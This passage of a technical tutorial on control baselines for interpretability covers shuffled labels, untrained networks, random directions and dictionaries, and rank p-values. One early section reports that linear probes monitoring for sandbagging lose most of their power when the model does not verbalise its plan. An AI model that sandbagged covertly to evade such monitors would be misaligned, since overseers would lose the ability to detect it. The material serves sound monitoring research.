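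Shuffling labels within each dataset would have exposed the problem. All the questions from one dataset have the same label, so the labels would stay the same after shuffling. The control probe would also score 100%, and selectivity would be zero. To tell whether a probe detects the type of reasoning or the source dataset, an experiment needs several types of reasoning within a dataset, or several datasets for each type so that the probe can be tested on a dataset left out of training.

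### Cues in the text

Probes that monitor models for bad behaviour have a similar weakness. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly, the prompt may tell the model to do so, or the model may mention its plan in its written reasoning. A probe can then score well by detecting those words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that filtering out such tokens lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. On models trained to sandbag without ever saying so, the probes scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. For biased behaviour, the corresponding scores were 0.58 and 0.74.

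*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes clearly depended on those words, but a probe with no information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probes ranked a harmless request above a malicious one more than 90% of the time. The edited prompts must still have differed in some systematic way that pushed the scores in the wrong direction, so removing the words did more than take away a cue.

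Format can cause the same confusion in probes for evaluation awareness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the source of prompts (tests or ordinary use) independently of their layout (rigid, like a benchmark's, or free-form). The probes mostly responded to the layout and did not generalise to free-form prompts. This is a serious concern for Heidari and colleagues' comparison of benchmark prompts with real conversations.

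One way to look for such cues is to test how well a classifier does with only the surface of the text. Abdelwahab and colleagues did this by averaging the word vectors that enter Llama-3-8B, before any layer has processed them. A probe on these averages detected ambition with 87% accuracy, while probes on the last token's activation at two deeper layers reached 91% and 92%. The words alone were therefore enough for most of the score on these short texts, even though the researchers had written each positive example to match the structure of a negative one. In longer stories, where only two sentences expressed the concept, a running average of the activations no longer tracked the concept, but the activation at the current word still tracked it. The network's processing of context matters in these stories, though the short examples hardly show it.

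## Networks that were never trained

If a probe does better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, the activations contain information about the label, but that information may have come directly from the input text. To find out what training contributed, researchers replace the network's weights with random ones and repeat the analysis.

### What a random layer keeps

In the simplest untrained network, each layer multiplies its input by a random matrix $M$ and then applies a ReLU. The multiplication is a random projection, so a wide layer roughly preserves distances and angles at that step. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, calculated what the ReLU then does to them. If two inputs are at an angle $\theta$, the angle $\theta'$ between the outputs satisfies

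$$\cos\theta' \approx \cos\theta + \psi, \qquad \psi = \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Pairs of inputs that are 30, 60 and 90 degrees apart end up about 28, 52 and 71 degrees apart after one untrained layer, and about 23, 36 and 43 degrees apart after five. The angles shrink, but pairs that started closer together stay closer together, and a readout can compensate for the smaller angles with larger weights.

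If $M$ preserves lengths on average and $\rho$ stands for the ReLU, distances change as follows:

$$\|\rho(Mx)-\rho(My)\|^2 \approx \tfrac12\|x-y\|^2 - \|x\|\,\|y\|\,\psi.$$

The original paper had a plus sign before the last term, so it concluded that random layers shrink distances most between points at small angles, which would pull members of the same class together. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) argued the opposite. The formula can be checked with two opposite vectors of length 1. Each ReLU responds to only one of them, so the outputs are perpendicular, each with a squared length of 1/2. The squared distance falls from 4 to 1, which is the result with a minus sign; a plus sign would give 3. In *Correction* (2020), Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein accepted that the formula was wrong and said that the error affected only one claim.

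A wide random ReLU layer shrinks every squared distance to between a quarter and a half of its original value. Similar inputs stay similar, which is all a probe needs. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a wide random layer with large enough random offsets approximately preserves distances. But a random layer has no information about classes. Giryes and colleagues point out that it distorts two pairs at the same angle equally, whether or not their members belong to the same class. A layer has to be trained to distort such pairs differently.

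Transformers are more complicated because they mix information between tokens. But they also add each layer's output to its input, which helps preserve the input. Each token starts as its own vector, even if that vector is random, so a probe can often recover the word and any property the word determines.

### Untrained networks that read sentences

Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text word by word and carry along a running state. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared LSTMs trained for several purposes with one that had random weights. Their multilayer probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The full training set had about 50,000 sentences. These are the accuracies for the first LSTM layer, with the largest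 two-directional language model as the trained network:

| Task and share of labels used | Most common tag for each word | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
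| Supertags, 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, the untrained LSTM achieved more than half of the trained LSTM's improvement over the most-common-tag baseline. With 1% of the labels, the untrained LSTM did worse than that baseline, while the trained one lost little accuracy on parts of speech. The gap between the two networks grew from 3 points with all the labels to 20 points with 1% of them.

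Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained LSTM memorise combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many training examples. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word a few positions away. Probes on the untrained LSTM did better than those on any trained one. Training had made the exact neighbouring words harder to recover, even though it made grammar easier to recover.

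Training can also make the property of interest harder to read. LSTMs trained to reproduce their own input (autoencoders) never beat the untrained LSTM on either tagging task when the probe had all the labels. An untrained network is therefore a baseline that trained networks do not always exceed.

### Random sentence encoders

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, studied how much training helps a network turn a sentence into a single vector. They compared random encoders with two trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought. InferSent had learned from labelled pairs of sentences, and SkipThought had trained for about a month to predict the sentences before and after a given one. The random encoders used pretrained word vectors, so this comparison measures only what training the encoder adds.

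One of the random encoders multiplied each 300-number word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then combined the resulting vectors, for example by taking the largest value in each position. The others were recurrent networks with random weights. Over ten tasks, including classifying film reviews and question types, the best random encoder scored on average 1.7 points lower than InferSent and 0.4 points higher than SkipThought, which was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors.

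Pooling the original word vectors gave 81.5% accuracy on classifying question types, and the simple projection raised this to 88.8%. Projecting an averaged 300-dimensional vector up to 4,096 dimensions gives a linear readout no new information, so most of this gain probably came from non-linear steps such as taking the maximum.

Wieting and Kiela also ran probing tasks that show where training helped:

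| Task | Random projection | Best random recurrent encoder | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words is in the sentence? | 97.1% | 94.1% | 93.5% | 79.9% |
| What tense is the main verb? | 86.3% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Are two neighbouring words swapped? | 49.8% | 62.9% | 57.3% | 69.4% |
| Are two clauses in reverse order? | 54.1% | 63.1% | 65.8% | 68.9% |

Random encoders did best when the answer depended on particular words. The simple projection ignores word order and scored close to 50% on the last two tasks. SkipThought did best on both, which was unexpected given its average over the ten main tasks. The choice of task, like a large amount of probe data, can therefore hide what training has added.

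### Comparing BERT with 100 random copies

A single untrained network may be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that uses many. If $c$ of $B$ randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+c}{B+1}.$$

The paper applies this test to BERT with 100 sets of random weights. For the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At the usual 5% threshold, at least five of the 100 random networks must have matched each trained layer. Training may still have added something, and the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers still contain information about parts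 of speech, but much of it is already in the token vectors.

The random score also depends heavily on the architecture and the probe, so researchers can't reuse a baseline from another network. When Li and colleagues used a multilayer probe on GPT-2 with random weights, it tagged only 48% of words correctly, compared with 94% for Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM.

### Sparse autoencoders on randomised Pythia

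The frozen SAE baselines kept a trained network and made part of the SAE random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the reverse and trained ordinary SAEs on randomised networks. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

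| Version | Token vectors | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, token vectors kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step 0 | Values before training | Values before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Trained |

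Matching the variance keeps the randomised weights at the same scale as the trained weights, whose scale can differ greatly from that at step 0. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had 64 latents per activation dimension, with 32 active per token, and were trained on 100 million tokens.

As in the earlier interpretability tests, a language model wrote explanations for a sample of latents, here 100 from each SAE. It then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the AUROC of these judgements.

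In Pythia-6.9B, the results for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of randomised networks about as well as those of trained ones. Trained and randomised networks differed more in interpretability when the models were small. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

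The noise control is the most informative comparison. Its latents are almost impossible to explain even though it keeps all the trained weights except the token vectors, while the fully randomised network's latents get good scores. The scores therefore depend mainly on whether each token has a consistent vector, which a network can have without training.

Heap and colleagues suggest one way in which random layers could preserve structure that an SAE can find. Suppose an input is a sum of a few dictionary vectors, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A random matrix $W$ turns it into

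$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the dictionary from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the same few entries of $z$ active, so an SAE may find the new dictionary about as easily as the old one. In experiments, word vectors even became easier to reconstruct from a few latents after passing through a small random network. Random layers may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it, and the paper leaves open which effect matters more in transformers.

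### Latents tied to one token

One reply to these results is that the latents of randomised networks mostly detect single tokens. Such latents get high automatic scores because an explanation like "fires on the word 'small'" makes it easy to predict when they will be active. An SAE on a trained network could have many richer latents without a higher average score.

The published examples support this reply. For each of the nine latents shown from randomised networks, the top three passages activated it on a single token, such as "small", "papers" or "trainers". Some of the explanations were poor. One described a latent that fired on "Stark" as representing people or entities with authority over something. The trained network's examples included a detector for "Security", but also a latent for economic development that fired on both "Development" and "Authority".

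Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may learn more from trained networks, and propose measuring how abstract latents are. They take the passages that activate a latent most and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, but in randomised ones it was generally lower and did not rise. Unlike the average interpretability score, this measure therefore distinguishes the two.

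High entropy alone does not show that a latent is meaningful. The noise control's latents had consistently high entropy because they fired on all sorts of tokens for no clear reason. Only the trained network had latents that combined high entropy with good explanations. Entropy also does not measure what the different tokens have in common. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, some latents recurred between SAE training runs and others did not, but both kinds included a low-entropy and a high-entropy group. The recurring latents included some for concepts that can be expressed in many words, while the others more often fired on punctuation or word fragments.

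Trained networks have many token-bound latents too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that single tokens could activate 76% of the latents in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the latents that ranked highest as "reasoning" features. Between 30% and 78% of them relied heavily on a small set of tokens, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Even in a trained network, a good explanation for one of these latents is weak evidence that the network has learned the concept the explanation describes.

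### Training and the choice of features

An untrained network helps to test whether training made information easier to read. It can't show whether 50 particular features are special, because those features don't exist in the untrained network. A researcher has to choose 50 new ones there. The earlier hypothetical can be extended with invented scores for both networks:

| Features given to the readout | Trained network | Same network with random weights |
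|---|---|---|
| 50 chosen features | 90% | 72% |
| 50 random directions | 88% | 70% |

Training adds 18 points in both rows, which is good evidence that it made the concept easier to read. Choosing the features adds only two points in both columns. A paper that reported only the top row would have a convincing untrained-network control but would not show whether its 50 features were better than random ones.

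A feature can also stand out from random directions in a network that was never trained. In a Pythia model with randomised weights, which has learned nothing about size, an SAE latent that fires on "small" can detect that word almost perfectly, while a typical random direction would do much worse.

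## How to build a random control

The score of random features depends on how one draws and then processes them. A badly built control can make the features being tested look more or less special than they are.

### Four ways to draw random features

The simplest scheme draws uniformly over all directions, as for Roger's untrained probes and the *k*/*d* null for subspaces.

A covariance-matched direction is sampled, without using the labels, from a Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$ as the activations, so it tends to point along directions in which the activations vary most. A random control can also be a randomly chosen latent from a trained SAE, or the difference between two randomly chosen activations.

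A two-dimensional example shows why uniform directions can be too weak a baseline. Suppose two equally common classes have means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The vertical variance is 1, and the horizontal variance is 5 because the gap between the classes adds 4. A learned horizontal direction classifies 97.7% of points correctly. If labels are used only to choose the sign of each random direction, uniform directions average 86% and covariance-matched ones 91%. About 5 points of the learned direction's 12-point lead over uniform directions therefore come from matching the covariance, which requires no labels.

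The choice can matter more with several features. The earlier example with 4,096 dimensions had 64 high-variance directions, and a full probe read either of two concepts with 98% accuracy. The same general rule for Gaussian classes gives these accuracies for 50 random directions:

| How the 50 directions are drawn | Concept in a high-variance direction | Concept in a low-variance direction |
|---|---|---|
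| Uniformly | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| With the activations' covariance | 0.97 | 0.53 |

If 50 learned features scored 97% on the prominent concept, they would beat the uniform directions by eight points but tie with the covariance-matched ones. For the faint concept, the uniform directions are the slightly stronger baseline, so it is safer to report both.

Covariance matching fails when one coordinate dominates the variance. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that one coordinate in Qwen2.5-7B held 59% of the variance. Nearly all the covariance-matched directions pointed along that coordinate, and the 95th percentile of the absolute cosine between pairs of them was 0.995, so no learned direction could stand out from this baseline. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before drawing the directions raised the effective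 rank from 1.0 to 39. This repair isn't always enough, because in one test it led to the opposite conclusion from another repair, removing the dominant coordinates.

### Differences between activations

Real activations have structure that a Gaussian lacks, such as clusters. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether this matters by pushing activations in various directions and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Covariance-matched directions changed them more than uniform ones did. Differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as covariance-matched directions, so covariance accounted for most of the gap between uniform directions and real differences. Earlier work had found that SAE reconstruction errors changed the model's predictions far more than uniform noise of the same size. The errors no longer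 looked unusual on average when compared with the new baselines, although results varied by layer.

Pushing an activation towards another one subtracts part of the original, and this subtraction has a large effect of its own. If the control direction is the difference between two activations, both should therefore come from texts other than the one that produced the original.

Random differences can also contain the direction that the probe is meant to find. If half the examples are positive, about half of all random pairs contain one example of each class, and the difference between the two includes that direction. Drawing the pairs from unrelated text makes this less likely.

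In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this kind of leakage. They built a direction for making Qwen3-14B less sycophantic by averaging the differences within 128 pairs of activations. For one control, they flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging, which amounts to shuffling the labels within pairs. A quarter of the resulting directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, whereas directions drawn uniformly at random had cosines of about 0.014.

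More pairs wouldn't solve the problem. With random signs, the average's component along the real direction and its total length both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Their ratio therefore stays the same, and it depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the real direction.

In a steering test, none of 320 uniform directions had as large an effect as the real one, but four of 320 sign-flipped directions did. All four were close to the real direction, with cosines above 0.80, so their large effects are weak evidence against it. Reports that use sign-flipped controls should therefore include the distribution of their cosines with the real direction.

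### Random latents from the same dictionary

Comparing chosen latents with random latents from the same SAE tests the selection of features but not the dictionary, because both sets come from it. A search through a dictionary of random vectors also finds some much better than average, so the chosen latents could outperform the random ones by a wide margin even if training had added nothing.

Random latents can also be a very weak baseline. Suppose that 125 of an SAE's 16,000 latents fire on an average token. Five latents picked at random would all be zero on at least 96% of tokens, so a readout can do little with them. The comparison is fairer if the random latents are chosen to fire about as often as the ones they are compared with.

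Random latents are more useful as a control for interventions, because their decoder vectors have the same norm as the tested latent's and come from the same training. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) used this control alongside uniform directions. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on synthetic medical notes, then tried to suppress patients' personal details by pushing activations against the decoder vector of one SAE latent. In some cases, an equally large push along a uniform direction suppressed the details more. They worried that a uniform direction might disrupt the model for unrelated reasons, since it is nearly perpendicular to the directions in which activations vary, so they also tried the decoder vectors of 20 other latents.

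The table gives the change in the average log-probability of the patient's name, where a more negative number means stronger suppression:

| Model and layer | Selected latent | Uniform directions | Other decoder vectors | Decoder vectors stronger than the selected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
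| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

The worry was unfounded for Gemma, where all 20 decoder vectors also beat the selected one. At layer 8 of Llama, the uniform control was misleading because it made the selected latent look more than twice as effective as chance, even though most other latents worked better.

The selected latent also had the advantage of scoring best in a search on separate examples, unlike the 20 others. The results where it did worse than them are therefore more convincing. Its better result at layer 16 of Llama is slightly less convincing, though the gap there is probably too large for the search to explain.

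### The matching rule

Learned and random features should differ only in the property under test. Both sets should have the same number of features, sparsity, selection step, type of readout, regularisation and data split.

A fixed regularisation penalty on large weights disadvantages features with small values, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. A fair comparison requires rescaling every feature to the same variance on the training data and choosing the penalty separately for each feature set by cross-validation. The sae-probes suite that Chanin recommends chooses its penalty by cross-validation.

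The selection step usually matters most. In the earlier example of two classes 20 standard deviations apart in 2,304 dimensions, a typical random direction scores 57%, while the best of 16,000 random directions scores about 80%. If a researcher compares the best of 16,000 learned latents with one random direction, a dictionary that had learned nothing would therefore appear to beat the random control by about 23 points.

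Adding more single directions doesn't help. If all 16,000 latents were really random directions, the best of them would still beat 999 further random directions with a probability of

$$\frac{16{,}000}{16{,}999} = 94\%.$$

In the correct control, the experimenter draws a dictionary of 16,000 random vectors, chooses the best vector using the training labels, and scores it on the test set. Each repetition starts with a new dictionary.

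Published controls often skip some of the steps. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for latents in Gemma-3-4B-IT that distinguish the model's default assistant voice from characters it plays. Their filters reduced 11,755 active latents at one layer to 108. The 50 random directions per layer went through only the last filter, which kept a direction if pushing activations along it changed the output consistently. Between 40% and 72% passed, so passing this filter is weak evidence that a direction means anything.

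None of the 86 random directions that passed made other characters behave like the assistant, while 15 of the 529 selected latents did. If random directions did this at the same rate as the latents in each layer, there would be about a 3% chance that none of the 86 would. So the difference is probably real, but it could come from the filters that the random directions skipped.

A direction fitted with labels needs a control that is also fitted, because a random direction involves no fitting. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore uses two controls, a covariance-matched random direction to test whether any typical direction has the effect, and a direction fitted to shuffled labels to test whether the fitting procedure alone produces it.

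### How many draws

A random control produces a distribution of scores, so a report should give the distribution's average, its spread and where the learned score falls in it. The rank p-value is calculated as it was for BERT and its 100 random copies. If *b* of *m* random sets score at least as high as the learned set, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+m)$. For example, if 12 of 999 random sets do, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

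The extra 1 in each place counts the learned set as one of the draws. If the learned set were no different from the random sets, it would be equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ ranks. This is only true if the random sets went through the same selection as the learned set, so breaking the matching rule also makes the p-value wrong.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that if one uses $b/m$ instead, with 1,000 draws for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any real effect. No correction for multiple tests could remove these false positives. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, the same number of draws per latent would produce about 16 of them.

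The number of draws limits how small a rank-based p-value can be. With ten draws, the minimum is 1/11, or 0.09, so a ten-seed control like the one for evaluation awareness cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 draws, and the 20 decoder vectors at layer 16 of Llama allow a minimum of 0.048. Correcting for several tests requires more draws. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws for each of three kinds of control, but after correction for three tests, their smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or 0.03. This was above their 1% threshold, so they increased the number to 320.

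Near the threshold, the estimated p-value is noisy. Estimating a p-value of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 1,900 draws, according to a calculation in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a study of protein structures that uses the same formula.

A p-value at its minimum gives little information about the size of an effect. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) compares fitted directions with 100 random draws in eight settings, and all eight p-values are 0.010, the lowest possible. The effects range from 0.138 to 0.761. Based on the spread of the random draws, these two extremes are about 4 and 21 standard deviations from zero.

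### Accuracy against the number of features

Comparing learned and random features at a single value of *k* can be misleading, because both sets reach the accuracy of a full probe when *k* is large enough. A tie at *k* = 500 may only mean that both have reached this ceiling. Plotting accuracy against *k* for both sets, with a band for the spread of the random draws, shows the values of *k* at which the learned features have an advantage.

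The gap in the number of features needed to reach a given accuracy is often easier to interpret than the gap in accuracy at a given number of features, *k*. If 5 learned features and 40 random ones both reach 90%, the learned features hold the information in an eighth as many dimensions. Researchers should choose the *k* for the main test in advance, because picking the *k* with the widest gap is another search for a favourable result.

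The same plot can be used for subspaces and interventions. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of an activation from one prompt to another and measured what share of the full effect on a model's moral judgement this reproduced. As the learned subspace grew from 1 to 3, 8 and 16 dimensions, the share rose from 0.05 to 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66. The share for random subspaces was close to zero at every size, so extra dimensions alone could not explain the rise.

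### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether an SAE has isolated the concept of a refund request. The researcher has 2,000 customer messages, half of them refund requests, and uses 1,200 for training and 800 for testing. The SAE has 16,000 latents. The researcher decides in advance to use five, then uses the training messages to choose them and fit a readout, which scores 91% on the test messages.

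The shuffled-label control repeats the whole procedure 999 times and scores 50% on average and 56% at most. The 91% therefore reflects a real relation between the latents and the labels. Five random latents from the same SAE, matched for how often they fire, average 54%, so the choice of latents also mattered.

Next, the researcher draws 999 random dictionaries, each with 16,000 covariance-matched vectors and thresholds that make its features fire as often as the SAE's latents. The researcher then repeats the selection and fits the same kind of readout for each dictionary. These dictionaries average 86%, and 95% of them score between 82% and 90%. Twelve reach 91% or more, so the p-value is 0.013. Uniform vectors average 83%, so the covariance-matched dictionaries are the stricter baseline.

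The p-value accounts for variation between the random draws but not for chance in which test messages were sampled, since every dictionary is tested on the same messages. Resampling the messages gives a 95% interval of 3 to 7 points for the SAE's lead over the random average.

The researcher then repeats the comparison for other values of *k*:

| Features | SAE latents | Random dictionaries (average) |
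|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 71% |
| 5 | 91% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 91% |
| 100 | 94% | 94% |

A probe on the full activations also scores 94%, so the curves have met by 100 features. Probes on the full activations of 19 copies of the network with random weights score between 79% and 86%. The trained network scores higher than all 19, which gives a p-value of 0.05.

The researcher can conclude that the activations contain information about refund requests, that training the network made this information easier to read, and that this SAE concentrates it in a few latents more than most random dictionaries do. The SAE's accuracy is 13 points higher than that of random dictionaries with one latent and 5 points higher with five. Reporting only that five latents detect refund requests with 91% accuracy would be true but misleading, because random dictionaries reach 86% and chance is 50%.

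### Which control tests which claim

None of these scores can show whether the network uses the five latents when it answers a customer. Testing this requires changing the latents and comparing the effect on the output with that of random changes of the same size.

| Control | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, from the first step that uses labels | The features are related to the labels |
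| Control task, or labels shuffled within groups | The probe does more than memorise words or detect the group |
| Uniform random directions | The chosen directions separate the classes better than arbitrary ones |
| Covariance-matched directions | They do better than directions in which the activations vary most |
| Random subspace of the same size | The subspace captures more than its number of dimensions implies |
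| Random latents from the same SAE | The selection of these latents mattered |
| Random dictionary with the same search | Training the SAE concentrated the concept in a few latents |
| Same network with random weights | Training the network made the concept easier to read |
| Intervention on the feature, compared with random interventions of the same size | The network uses the feature |
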